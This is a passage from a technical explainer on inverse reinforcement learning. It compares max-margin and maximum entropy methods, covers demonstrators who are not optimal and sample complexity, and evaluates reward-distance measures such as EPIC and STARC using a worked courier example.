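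A larger λ recovers some of the lost information. Once λ exceeds 2p − 1, the hinge lead is (2p − 1)/λ, so at λ = 1 the three rows of the table have leads of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. But with equal losses, only the length of the estimate changes, and its direction is still (0.6, 0.8).

### Matching totals with maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model omits something the demonstrator responds to. For example, if the courier takes B whenever it rains, the choice looks random to an observer whose model has no feature for rain.

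Their method keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Many mixtures of routes can satisfy this, and some favour particular routes for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P, which is the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the totals. The mathematics is short. Attach a multiplier to each feature total, collected in a vector w, and another multiplier c to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each path ζ to zero gives

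−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + c = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths. This is the softmax model, and the multipliers are the reward weights.

When each action has only one possible outcome, fitting w by maximum likelihood is a convex problem. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the model's expected feature totals. At the maximum, these totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. MMP's update compares the demonstrator's totals with those of a single plan instead of the model's average over all paths.

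A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm makes two passes over the states. For each state, the backward pass sums exp(reward) over all the paths that continue from it. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass then follows those probabilities from the start and adds up how often each state is visited, which gives the expected totals. For actions with random outcomes, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later proposed an exact treatment in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

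If the courier chooses by the softmax rule with w* = (0.8, 0.6), the shares are about 54% for E, 37% for B and 9% for A. With enough walks, the observer learns that E's reward exceeds B's by 0.4 and A's by 1.8. Only (0.8, 0.6) gives both differences, so maximum entropy recovers w* exactly, including its length. Even with unlimited records, MMP with unit losses and λ near 0 returns (0.6, 0.8), which is 16 degrees from w*.

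### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on real driving. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched it to a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments. Of the roughly 13,000 resulting trips, they discarded about 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The reward's 22 features counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each kind.

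Each model predicted a route from a trip's start and destination. The first results column is the average share of distance that the predicted route had in common with the driver's, and the second is the share of trips with at least 90% overlap.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
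| Action-based softmax, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based softmax, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The action-based models, which include some Bayesian methods, apply a softmax to each turn rather than to the whole route. As a result, they can give equally good routes different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, a driver choosing turn by turn takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third.

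Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead over the other models is statistically significant. Its advantage over MMP is 3.5 percentage points of distance and about 475 more trips at the 90% level, so the objection matters in practice. The size of the gap is still open to doubt, because they don't give the margin loss or λ they used for MMP, and both can change its weights.

Some of the drivers' apparent noise also came from missing features. When the researchers later added time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, they reported 82.6% of distance matched and 61.0% of trips at the 90% level. That gain is about as large as the earlier one from replacing MMP, but the two evaluations may not be exactly comparable because their fastest-route scores differ slightly. None of these figures measures estimation error, because nobody knows the drivers' true weights.

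### What the margin method offers in return

Maximum entropy gets its extra information by assuming how the demonstrator errs, an assumption MMP does not make. Suppose the courier has a friend on route A and, because of visits, takes E on 60% of walks, A on 35% and B on 5%. Under the softmax model, the visits count as evidence about shade and quiet, and the estimate is (0.71, 1.60), which is 29 degrees from w*. MMP still returns (0.6, 0.8). With unit losses and λ near 0, it returns that vector whenever the courier takes E on more than half of the walks.

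The softmax model's estimates also depend on how the observer counts routes. Suppose the courier takes E on 60% of days and B on 40%. E's estimated lead over B is ln(60/40) = 0.41. If a second street has the same totals as B and the courier alternates between the two, taking each on 20% of days, the estimated lead rises to ln(60/20) = 1.10, even though the courier still takes E on 60% of days. The hinge lead is 1 in both cases.

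The methods also differ computationally, since MMP needs only a planner while maximum entropy needs sums over paths. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues restricted these sums to a smaller set of reasonably good paths to save time.

The softmax model is the better choice for an observer who wants the weights and has enough varied records to check the model's predicted frequencies. If those frequencies don't match the records, the model's extra precision is false. An observer who only needs the usual route, and sees it most of the time, loses little by using the max-margin method.

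### When minimising the hinge picks the right route

The requirement that E have more than half of the walks is an example of a general result. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, studied what the hinge objective selects when data are unlimited, regularisation vanishes and the scores can take any values. They call the objective consistent if the scores that minimise it always rank highest an output with the lowest expected margin loss. With two outputs, the objective is consistent, and the best score is exactly 1 for every probability strictly between one half and 1, as in the courier's case.

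With more than two outputs, consistency requires the margin loss to be a distance, which means, among other things, that going through a third output never shortens the path between two others. In addition, for any three outputs there must be an output, possibly one of the three, that lies exactly between each pair. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary but leave open whether it is sufficient. They prove consistency for distances along a tree, where a single path connects any two points. They also extend an earlier result by Liu, showing that any distance gives consistency if one output has a probability of at least one half.

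The hinge estimate can go wrong when a courier takes E on 40% of days and A and B on 30% each. If every route has a loss of 1 against every other, no route lies between the other two. The hinge objective is then lowest when all the scores are equal, so the estimate is zero, even though E is the most common choice. The softmax estimate is (0.17, 0.23), which makes E the best route. If only the loss between A and B changes, from 1 to 2, the routes lie on a line with E in the middle and the hinge estimate becomes (0.6, 0.8).

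Ordinary path losses can fail the condition. Suppose three routes of six blocks each have no blocks in common, and the loss counts the blocks on one route that aren't on the other. The loss between any two routes is 6, so z would have to be at a loss of 3 from each, which means sharing three blocks with every route. That would take nine blocks, but z has only six. Demonstrators who spread their choices over many separate routes are therefore a problem for MMP, and collecting more records doesn't solve it.

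Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose the Restricted-Max-Margin loss as a fix. The ordinary hinge loss can be written as a maximum over all probability distributions on outputs. The restricted version allows only distributions for which the demonstrated output would be the best prediction, and it is consistent when all losses equal 1. The Max-Min-Margin loss is consistent for every margin loss. It isn't yet clear how to compute the restricted maximum efficiently for large structured problems, so neither loss is a simple replacement in a planner. Consistency concerns only which route ranks first, so it doesn't help to find w* within the feasible set.

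### When nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

If most couriers take B by mistake, both MMP and maximum entropy will infer a reward under which B is best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a paper from May 2026, avoids this by having someone declare, for each demonstrator, an upper bound ε on how much reward that demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method then keeps every reward that satisfies all the bounds.

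For example, scaling the courier's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 gives true weights of (0.57, 0.43), so E scores 3.57, B 3.29 and A 2.29. Suppose the observer sees one courier who takes A and another who takes B, but nobody who takes E. The true shortfall is 1.29 for the courier who takes A and 0.29 for the one who takes B.

| Declared bounds for A, B | Remaining weights on shade | True weight included? | Best route |
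| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3, 0.3 | 0.567 to 0.575 | yes | E |
| 2, 1 | 0.333 to 0.714 | yes | E, or B above 0.667 |
| 1, 0.6 | 0.467 to 0.500 | no | E |

With accurate bounds, the two imperfect couriers' routes determine the weights almost completely and show that a route neither took is best. Looser bounds also allow some weights that favour B. The bounds in the last row are too strict and exclude the true weights, but the observer cannot tell this from the result because other weights still satisfy them. Most of the precision in the first row comes from the declared bounds, which are facts about the true reward.

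The paper proves two guarantees that hold when the bounds don't exclude the true reward. The first limits the remaining error by how far some mixture of the demonstrators is from optimal behaviour, plus that mixture's declared shortfall. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's bound. In the table's first row, the bound for the courier on A rules out weights that put too much on shade, and the bound for the courier on B rules out weights that put too little on it.

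The experiments used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers scored policies under the recovered reward and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best one. A shortfall of zero means the recovered reward makes the right behaviour optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy baseline, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because a reward fitted to the pooled records favours the common mistakes.

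In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks, using demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. Both experiments support the claim that imperfect demonstrators can complement each other, but neither compares the method with MMP. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

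An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), also uses imperfect demonstrators to narrow the feasible set, but it assumes an optimal demonstrator is available too.

### Estimating how the world responds

Even with a flawless expert, a problem remains if the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies the case where the observer knows the expert's complete policy but has to estimate these probabilities from sampled trajectories.

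They start from Ng and Russell's condition, which gives a row of numbers F_ai for each state i and each action a that the expert didn't take. A reward vector R is feasible when F_ai·R ≥ 0 for every row. If we plot each row as a point, a feasible R defines a flat surface through the origin with all the points on one side. Whether a useful R exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points. For the courier, the points are E − A and E − B, and adding a fourth route can produce any of the three possible regimes.

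| Regime | Position of the origin | Rewards that fit | Courier example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Inside the hull | None except trivial ones | Fourth route (5, 4): only zero weights fit |
| 2 | On the hull's boundary | Some, but always with a tie | Fourth route (3, 5): only the direction (2, 1) fits |
| 3 | Outside the hull | Infinitely many, with a strict lead | No fourth route: the 45-degree cone |

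Komanduru and Honorio describe regime 1 as having no nonzero reward that fits, although in an MDP constant rewards still do. Regime 2 cannot be handled reliably with estimated data, because a small error moves the problem into another regime. If the observer records the fourth route as (3, 5.1) instead of (3, 5), the problem falls in regime 1, and if the record is (3, 4.9), it falls in regime 3. No finite number of samples can rule out such an error.

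They therefore assume regime 3 and measure how far inside it the problem lies. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R* with an L1 norm of 1 satisfies F_ai·R* ≥ β for every row, with β above zero. The courier's problem has β = 0.71, from scaling (0.6, 0.8) to an L1 norm of 1. Their program is

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂_ai·R ≥ 1 for every state i and every other action a,

where F̂ is the estimate of F. This is a support vector machine with an L1 norm and no slack.

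The proof shows why the norm matters. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within ε of its true value and ε is less than β.

1. The reward R* satisfies F̂_ai·R* ≥ β − ε. Dividing it by β − ε gives a reward that meets the program's constraints, so the solution R̂ has an L1 norm of at most 1/(β − ε).
2. Replacing F̂ by F changes F̂_ai·R̂ by at most ε‖R̂‖₁, so F_ai·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε).
3. The right-hand side is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2.

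With errors that small, the expert's policy is optimal under R̂ in the real environment. Let n be the number of states, k the number of actions, d the largest number of states that can follow a given state and action, and α a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio show that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

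m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · [((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ).

For n = k = d = 5, γ = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the three factors are 6,400, 144 and 7.6, and their product is about 7 million, which is a lot of data for five states. In the proof, one action from one starting state reaches all five states, so α can't exceed 1/5, and at α = 1/5 the product rises to about 35 million. With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 10 billion.

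An observer can check the result afterwards without knowing β. Step 2 of the proof shows that R̂ works if its L1 norm is at most 1/ε, and the observer can calculate a suitable ε from the number of samples. In the 7-million-sample example, ε is 0.05, so any solution with a norm of 20 or less passes this check.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of states. The earlier upper bound, which applies when every state can follow every other, is about a factor of n higher, at n² log(nk), where k is the number of actions. Estimating the entire feasible set of rewards can take more data than finding one reward inside it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* gives a lower bound for that task that grows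 with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

In their 2019 experiments, Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random MDPs with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. They estimated transition probabilities from trajectories with random actions, solved for a reward R̂, and checked whether F_ai·R̂ ≥ 0 held under the true probabilities. As the number of samples grew, their program's success rate rose to nearly 100%, while Ng and Russell's linear program remained far behind. A multiplicative-weights method, Bayesian IRL and a Gaussian process method also remained far behind in the seven-state test.

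Part of the explanation is probably that the test is strict, since it fails a reward if any row is even slightly negative. Ng and Russell's program allows ties under the estimated probabilities, and a small error can turn a tie into a violation. The L1 program builds in a lead of 1 for every row. The experiment supports using that lead when dynamics are uncertain, but it doesn't show that the other methods' policies performed badly, because a policy that isn't exactly optimal can still lose very little reward.

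Success in this test also doesn't show whether R̂ is the expert's own reward. In the earlier cat example, the program requires the sill's reward to exceed the floor's by at least 1. Rewards of (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) for sill and floor all do so with an L1 norm of 1. All three therefore solve the program and count as successes, and even perfect knowledge of the dynamics doesn't help to choose between them.

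## Measuring how accurate the weights are

In Komanduru and Honorio's test, a reward succeeds if it makes the expert's policy optimal. The courier's estimate ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) passes, although the true weights are w* = (0.8, 0.6). The same estimate is close by some other measures and completely wrong by others, so readers need to know which measure was used to interpret an accuracy figure.

### Six measures of one estimate

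The relative error is ‖ŵ − w*‖ / ‖w*‖, which is 0.28 here. An estimate of all zeros scores 1. This measure compares lengths as well as directions, so (6, 8) scores 9.0, far worse than the all-zeros estimate, even though it ranks every route exactly as ŵ does.

The angle θ between ŵ and w* ignores their lengths. It is 16 degrees, and its cosine is 0.96. When both vectors have length 1, the relative error equals 2 sin(θ/2), so any one of the three numbers determines the other two. The cosine is the easiest to misread because it stays near 1 even for fairly large angles. Every nonzero vector in the courier's feasible cone has a cosine of at least 0.82 with w*. A direction drawn at random from the cone would be 14.6 degrees from w* on average, slightly closer than ŵ.

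Value loss is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy planned with ŵ, so it compares behaviour instead of weights. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages it over starting states and calls it regret, a suitable target when the aim is a good policy rather than the reward itself. Arora and Doshi also recommend comparing values, since two rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. On the three original routes, a planner using ŵ takes E, so its value loss is zero. Every vector inside the feasible cone gives the same result, so value loss can't distinguish between them.

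A new map can. In the second neighbourhood, the courier's route and its rival differ by (1, −1). Their true scores are 4.4 and 4.2, but ŵ gives 4.0 and 4.2. A planner using ŵ therefore picks the wrong route and loses 0.2. That is only 5% of the better route's value, but it is everything that was at stake in the choice. (An observer could add this choice to the demonstrations, but here it serves only as a test.)

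A fifth measure is the share of the demonstrated path that the plan reproduces, which is 100% for ŵ on the first map. This measure counts all departures from the path equally, but Arora and Doshi point out that a single wrong action can ruin a task, while two different policies can both be optimal.

The last measure checks whether the reward agrees with someone's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

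TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. TAC runs from −1 to 1. The courier prefers E to B, B to A and E to A. The estimate gets both comparisons with E right but ties A and B, so its TAC is 2/√6 = 0.82. Adding the pair from the second neighbourhood lowers it to 1/√12 = 0.29.

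| Measure | Result for ŵ | Needs the true reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative error | 0.28 | yes |
| Angle (cosine) | 16° (0.96) | yes |
| Value loss, first map | 0 | yes |
| Value loss, second map | 0.2, the most possible | yes |
| Demonstrated path reproduced, first map | 100% | no |
| TAC, first map only | 0.82 | no, but needs preferences |
| TAC, both maps | 0.29 | no, but needs preferences |

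Researchers usually compute the measures that need the true reward in simulations, where they chose that reward themselves. The one exception is that if the expert is optimal and the plan reproduces the expert's path, the value loss on that map is zero whatever w* is. Outside simulations, an observer can measure path overlap on held-out demonstrations, or ask the expert to compare routes they didn't take. TAC can be useful even when the true reward is known. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training policies would take a lot of computation, and because TAC checks how a reward ranks all the test trajectories, not just the best ones.

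### Potential shaping

Relative error and angle can also penalise differences that have no effect on behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change behaviour, and neither does potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines potential shaping as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state.

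These additions cancel along a trajectory. The discounted potential that one step adds for reaching a state is exactly what the next step subtracts for leaving it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T).

If Φ is bounded, the last term goes to zero over an infinite discounted run, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Shaping therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that any other additive change alters the set of optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities.

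Suppose the true rewards for the cat in the first section are 1 for the sill and 0 for the floor, while Ng and Russell's program returns 1 and −1. The relative error is 1, as bad as guessing zero for both. But the two rewards rank all the cat's policies identically, because doubling the true rewards and subtracting 1 gives the program's answer, and neither step changes the ranking. Subtracting 1 everywhere is shaping with Φ = 10 in both states, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

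According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any reward that explains the policy of an expert who follows a softmax rule gives the correct difference in value between two other policies, provided that the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters when either of those changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward, for example to learn whether a cat dislikes the floor. The transition probabilities must stay the same because the paper's rewards depend only on the state and action, so a shaping term in such a reward is an average over next states. That term no longer cancels if the probabilities of reaching those states change.

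### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore scale and shaping. It has two steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

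The added terms in step 1 cancel any potential, and correlation ignores positive scaling. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, 1 means exact opposites, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71. For the cat, with states drawn evenly, the true reward becomes 0.45 for any move that ends on the sill and −0.45 for any that ends on the floor. The program's answer becomes 0.9 and −0.9 for the same moves. The correlation between the two is 1, so the distance is 0.

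Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound also applies in new environments, as long as the coverage is adequate there. It is very loose, though. For the cat, with all eight combinations of state, action and next state equally likely, K is 8 and the factor in front of ‖R‖₂D is 1,280. No policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is informative only for distances of about 0.01 or less.

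EPIC's standard form also requires rewards for transitions that may never occur. This means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, so *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a variant, DARD, that takes the environment's dynamics into account. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states but fewer than 400 different transitions for an agent that moves one cell at a time. They find that both EPIC and DARD are sensitive to missing transitions, and propose a third distance that is less sensitive to them.

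### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that regret should be measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, which EPIC's bound does not do. That gap can be tiny even when the reward is large. The courier's second neighbourhood is a mild case, where the loss of 0.2 is small compared with 4.4 but equals the whole gap between the two routes.

Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) distances have three steps:

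1. Put each reward into a standard form that removes shaping, along with any difference that disappears when rewards are averaged over possible next states. One way is to choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, compute its value function V under the reward, and replace each reward by the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).
2. Divide the result by its norm, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

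In the cat example, with a policy that stays or moves at random, step 1 gives ±0.45 and ±0.9, the same values as EPIC. Step 2 makes the two sets of values equal, so the distance is again 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove an upper bound on regret. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's value under rewards R₁ and R₂. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

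J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where the constant U is the same for all rewards. There is a matching lower bound with another constant, because some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form.

These bounds cover every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones, so they are demanding for a max-margin estimate. On the first map, ŵ scores A and B equally, so it does not rule out replacing B with A. The courier would then lose 1.4 out of a possible 1.8, or 78%, even though the value loss on the same map is zero.

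Up to constant factors, every STARC distance measures the angle between two rewards after discarding the parts that no available policy can affect. For example, suppose the observer adds the number of blocks walked as a third feature and estimates the weights as (0.8, 0.6, 5) when the true weights are (0.8, 0.6, 0). The angle between the two weight vectors is 79 degrees, but the STARC distance is 0 because the third weight doesn't change how the available policies rank. Those policies depend on the environment, so the distance needs recomputing for a new map.

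### Do these distances predict what a policy will do?

In random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but 0.90 on its own would have wrongly suggested that the shaped copy was far from the true reward.

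Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze. Rewards learned from labels or preferences had EPIC distances below 0.1 from the true reward, and policies trained on them performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even after a wall had moved. Two rewards from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward together, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on them did badly. The policies learned alongside those rewards did well in the original maze, so testing only those policies would not have shown that the rewards were inaccurate.

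The measured distance also depends on the choice of coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward with a false goal that agents rarely reach by acting at random. With coverage from random behaviour, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward, but policies trained on it failed. With a mix of expert and random behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40.

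More recent evidence, from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), is less favourable to EPIC. The paper studied reward functions that language models wrote and revised for simulated robots. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and the trained policies' benchmark scores was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another. The regret bound concerns optimal policies, so this result doesn't contradict it. With limited training, a policy's score also depends on how easy the reward is to learn from, and shaping can change that without changing the EPIC distance. The researchers also measured distance only on a competent policy's transitions, which are a narrow sample and can miss a false goal. The result is a warning about using EPIC to predict training success, but it doesn't test max-margin estimates because the rewards didn't come from IRL.

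Agreement with preferences is a similarly limited measure. For reward models used to train language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on a general benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that benchmark was negatively correlated with improvement in the trained model, and that accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better guide.

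TAC helped people who were choosing weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen TAC scores, and 20% when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

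### Reading an accuracy claim

1. Which measure is it? Zero value loss on the training map is compatible with every vector inside the feasible set, so it isn't evidence of accurate weights.
2. Whose truth is it? In simulations it is a reward that the researchers chose, and that reward can be a poor stand-in for what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies earned over 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.
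3. How did the researchers choose λ? If they picked the value with the lowest error against w*, the result is a best case.
4. Is the test environment the same as the training environment? The courier's estimate was perfect on one map and wrong on the next.
5. Which trivial guess must it beat? Equal weights, scaled to length 1, have a relative error of 0.14, half that of ŵ, and they don't require watching the courier at all.

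## What experiments have found about accuracy

Most experiments with max-margin methods, including Abbeel and Ng's gridworld tests and the Pittsburgh taxi study, measure behaviour instead of estimation error. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured estimation error using simulated agents that decide when to stop gathering evidence. They report that a regularised max-margin method can recover such an agent's costs with up to 95% accuracy.

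### Agents that decide when to stop

In sequential hypothesis testing, an inspector might have to work out which of four faults a machine has. Each test costs 1 and gives a noisy reading. The inspector eventually stops testing and names a fault, and a wrong answer has a cost that depends on both the true fault and the named one. With four faults there are 12 possible mistakes, so the observer has 12 costs to infer. These costs are reward weights with the sign reversed, and the matching feature expectations are the probabilities of the 12 mistakes.

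The observer watches the same inspector in several environments that differ only in the penalties for mistakes. For each environment, the observer knows how often the inspector gives each answer for each true fault, and how many tests the inspector runs on average. The observer doesn't see the readings or know how reliable they are, so it can't use Abbeel and Ng's loop, which has to compute the best policy for each new set of weights.

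Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead compare the inspector's own strategies with each other. Let L_m be the list of costs in environment m, e_m the probabilities of the mistakes under the strategy that the inspector used there, and C_m the average number of tests. If the inspector chose well, then

L_m·e_m + C_m ≤ L_m·e_n + C_n for every other environment n.

In words, the strategy from environment m must cost no more there than any strategy the inspector used elsewhere. Further inequalities require each final answer to have the lowest expected cost, given how likely each fault is when the inspector gives that answer. All these inequalities are linear in the costs, and together they define the feasible set. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that a solution exists exactly when the inspector's strategies could all be optimal among those on record, a weaker condition than being optimal among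 all possible strategies.

A simplified case with three environments, and a single cost L for any mistake, shows what the comparisons can reveal.

| Environment | Average tests | Chance of a mistake | Values of L that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | at most 16.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | at least 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 14% | 16.7 to 25 |

In environment 3, the strategy from environment 1 would have saved the inspector one test but led to 6 percentage points more mistakes. Rejecting it makes sense only if L is at least 1/0.06, or 16.7. The strategy from environment 2 would have needed one more test and avoided 4 percentage points of mistakes, so rejecting it makes sense only if L is at most 1/0.04, or 25.

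The courier's walk revealed only the ratio between two weights. Here the known price of a test fixes the scale, so the observer can estimate absolute costs. The comparisons also rule out a zero cost for mistakes in environments 2 and 3, because an inspector who didn't mind mistakes wouldn't pay for extra tests. Strategies from more environments would narrow the ranges. But the estimate for the most careful strategy would still have no upper limit, because there is no more careful strategy to compare it with.

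### An error of 4%

For their main accuracy test, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy simulated 100 environments with four equally likely states, one for each fault. The readings came from normal distributions with means 2 apart and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a single reading gave little information about the state. They drew the 1,200 true costs at random between 4 and 10, and estimated the agent's behaviour from 10 million trials, which leaves very little sampling error.

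To get a single estimate, they maximised the sum of the margins minus an L2 penalty, the kind of objective that produced the U-shaped error curve in the courier example. They varied λ from 0 to 100 and compared each estimate with the true costs. The lowest relative error was 0.042, and the error started to rise sharply when λ reached about 75.

Someone who knew only the range of the costs could have guessed 7 for every cost. That guess would have a relative error of about 0.24, or "76% accuracy" on the same scale. The reported estimate is much better, with a typical error of 0.3 on a single cost, compared with 1.7 for the guess.

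However, the researchers used the true costs to find the best λ, so 0.042 is a best case, and the "up to" in the claim matters.

### The published objective doesn't match the result

The formula for the estimate has at least one misprint. It defines the estimate as the costs that minimise the regularised margin, but according to the text, the method maximises it. Maximising must be intended, because the penalty makes the objective fall without limit as the costs grow, so it has no minimum.

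Correcting the misprint isn't enough. The formula includes no constraints, and without them the maximum is easy to calculate. In the three-environment example, the margins for environment 1 add up to (0.10 − 0.20)L + (0.14 − 0.20)L = −0.16L, plus a constant. Doing the same for the other two and adding the penalty gives estimates of

−0.08/λ, 0.07/λ and 0.01/λ.

Environment 1 gets a negative cost, which would mean the inspector benefits from making mistakes there. The three estimates also add up to zero, whatever λ is. The same happens in the large experiment, where the estimates of each of the 12 costs must average zero over the 100 environments. The true costs average 7, so even an estimate that got every difference between environments exactly right would have a relative error of about 0.97. An unconstrained program therefore couldn't have produced an error of 0.042.

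The published text suggests that constraints were present, since it places the estimate for λ = 0 inside the feasible set. But imposing the feasibility inequalities creates other conflicts. At λ = 0, the cost in environment 2 of the small example could grow without limit, and its margins would grow with it, so there would be no maximum. The same happens in the large experiment if the environment with the fewest mistakes also has answers that are more likely to be right than any alternative. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also say that an infinite λ makes the estimate zero, but zero satisfies the inequalities only if the agent runs the same average number of tests in every environment.

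The position of the sharp rise is also hard to explain. With 100 environments and four equally likely states, raising one cost by 1 adds at most about 25 to the summed margins. If that cost is already 4 or more, the same change adds at least 8λ to the penalty. Once λ passes about 3, the penalty therefore grows faster than the margins throughout the true range of costs, yet the reported error stays low until λ reaches about 75.

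The program the researchers ran must have differed from the one printed in the paper, perhaps in its scaling and in some limit on the costs. If the limit was the true range of 4 to 10, part of the accuracy came from giving the program that range. The researchers say their code is public, so someone could settle the question by running it.

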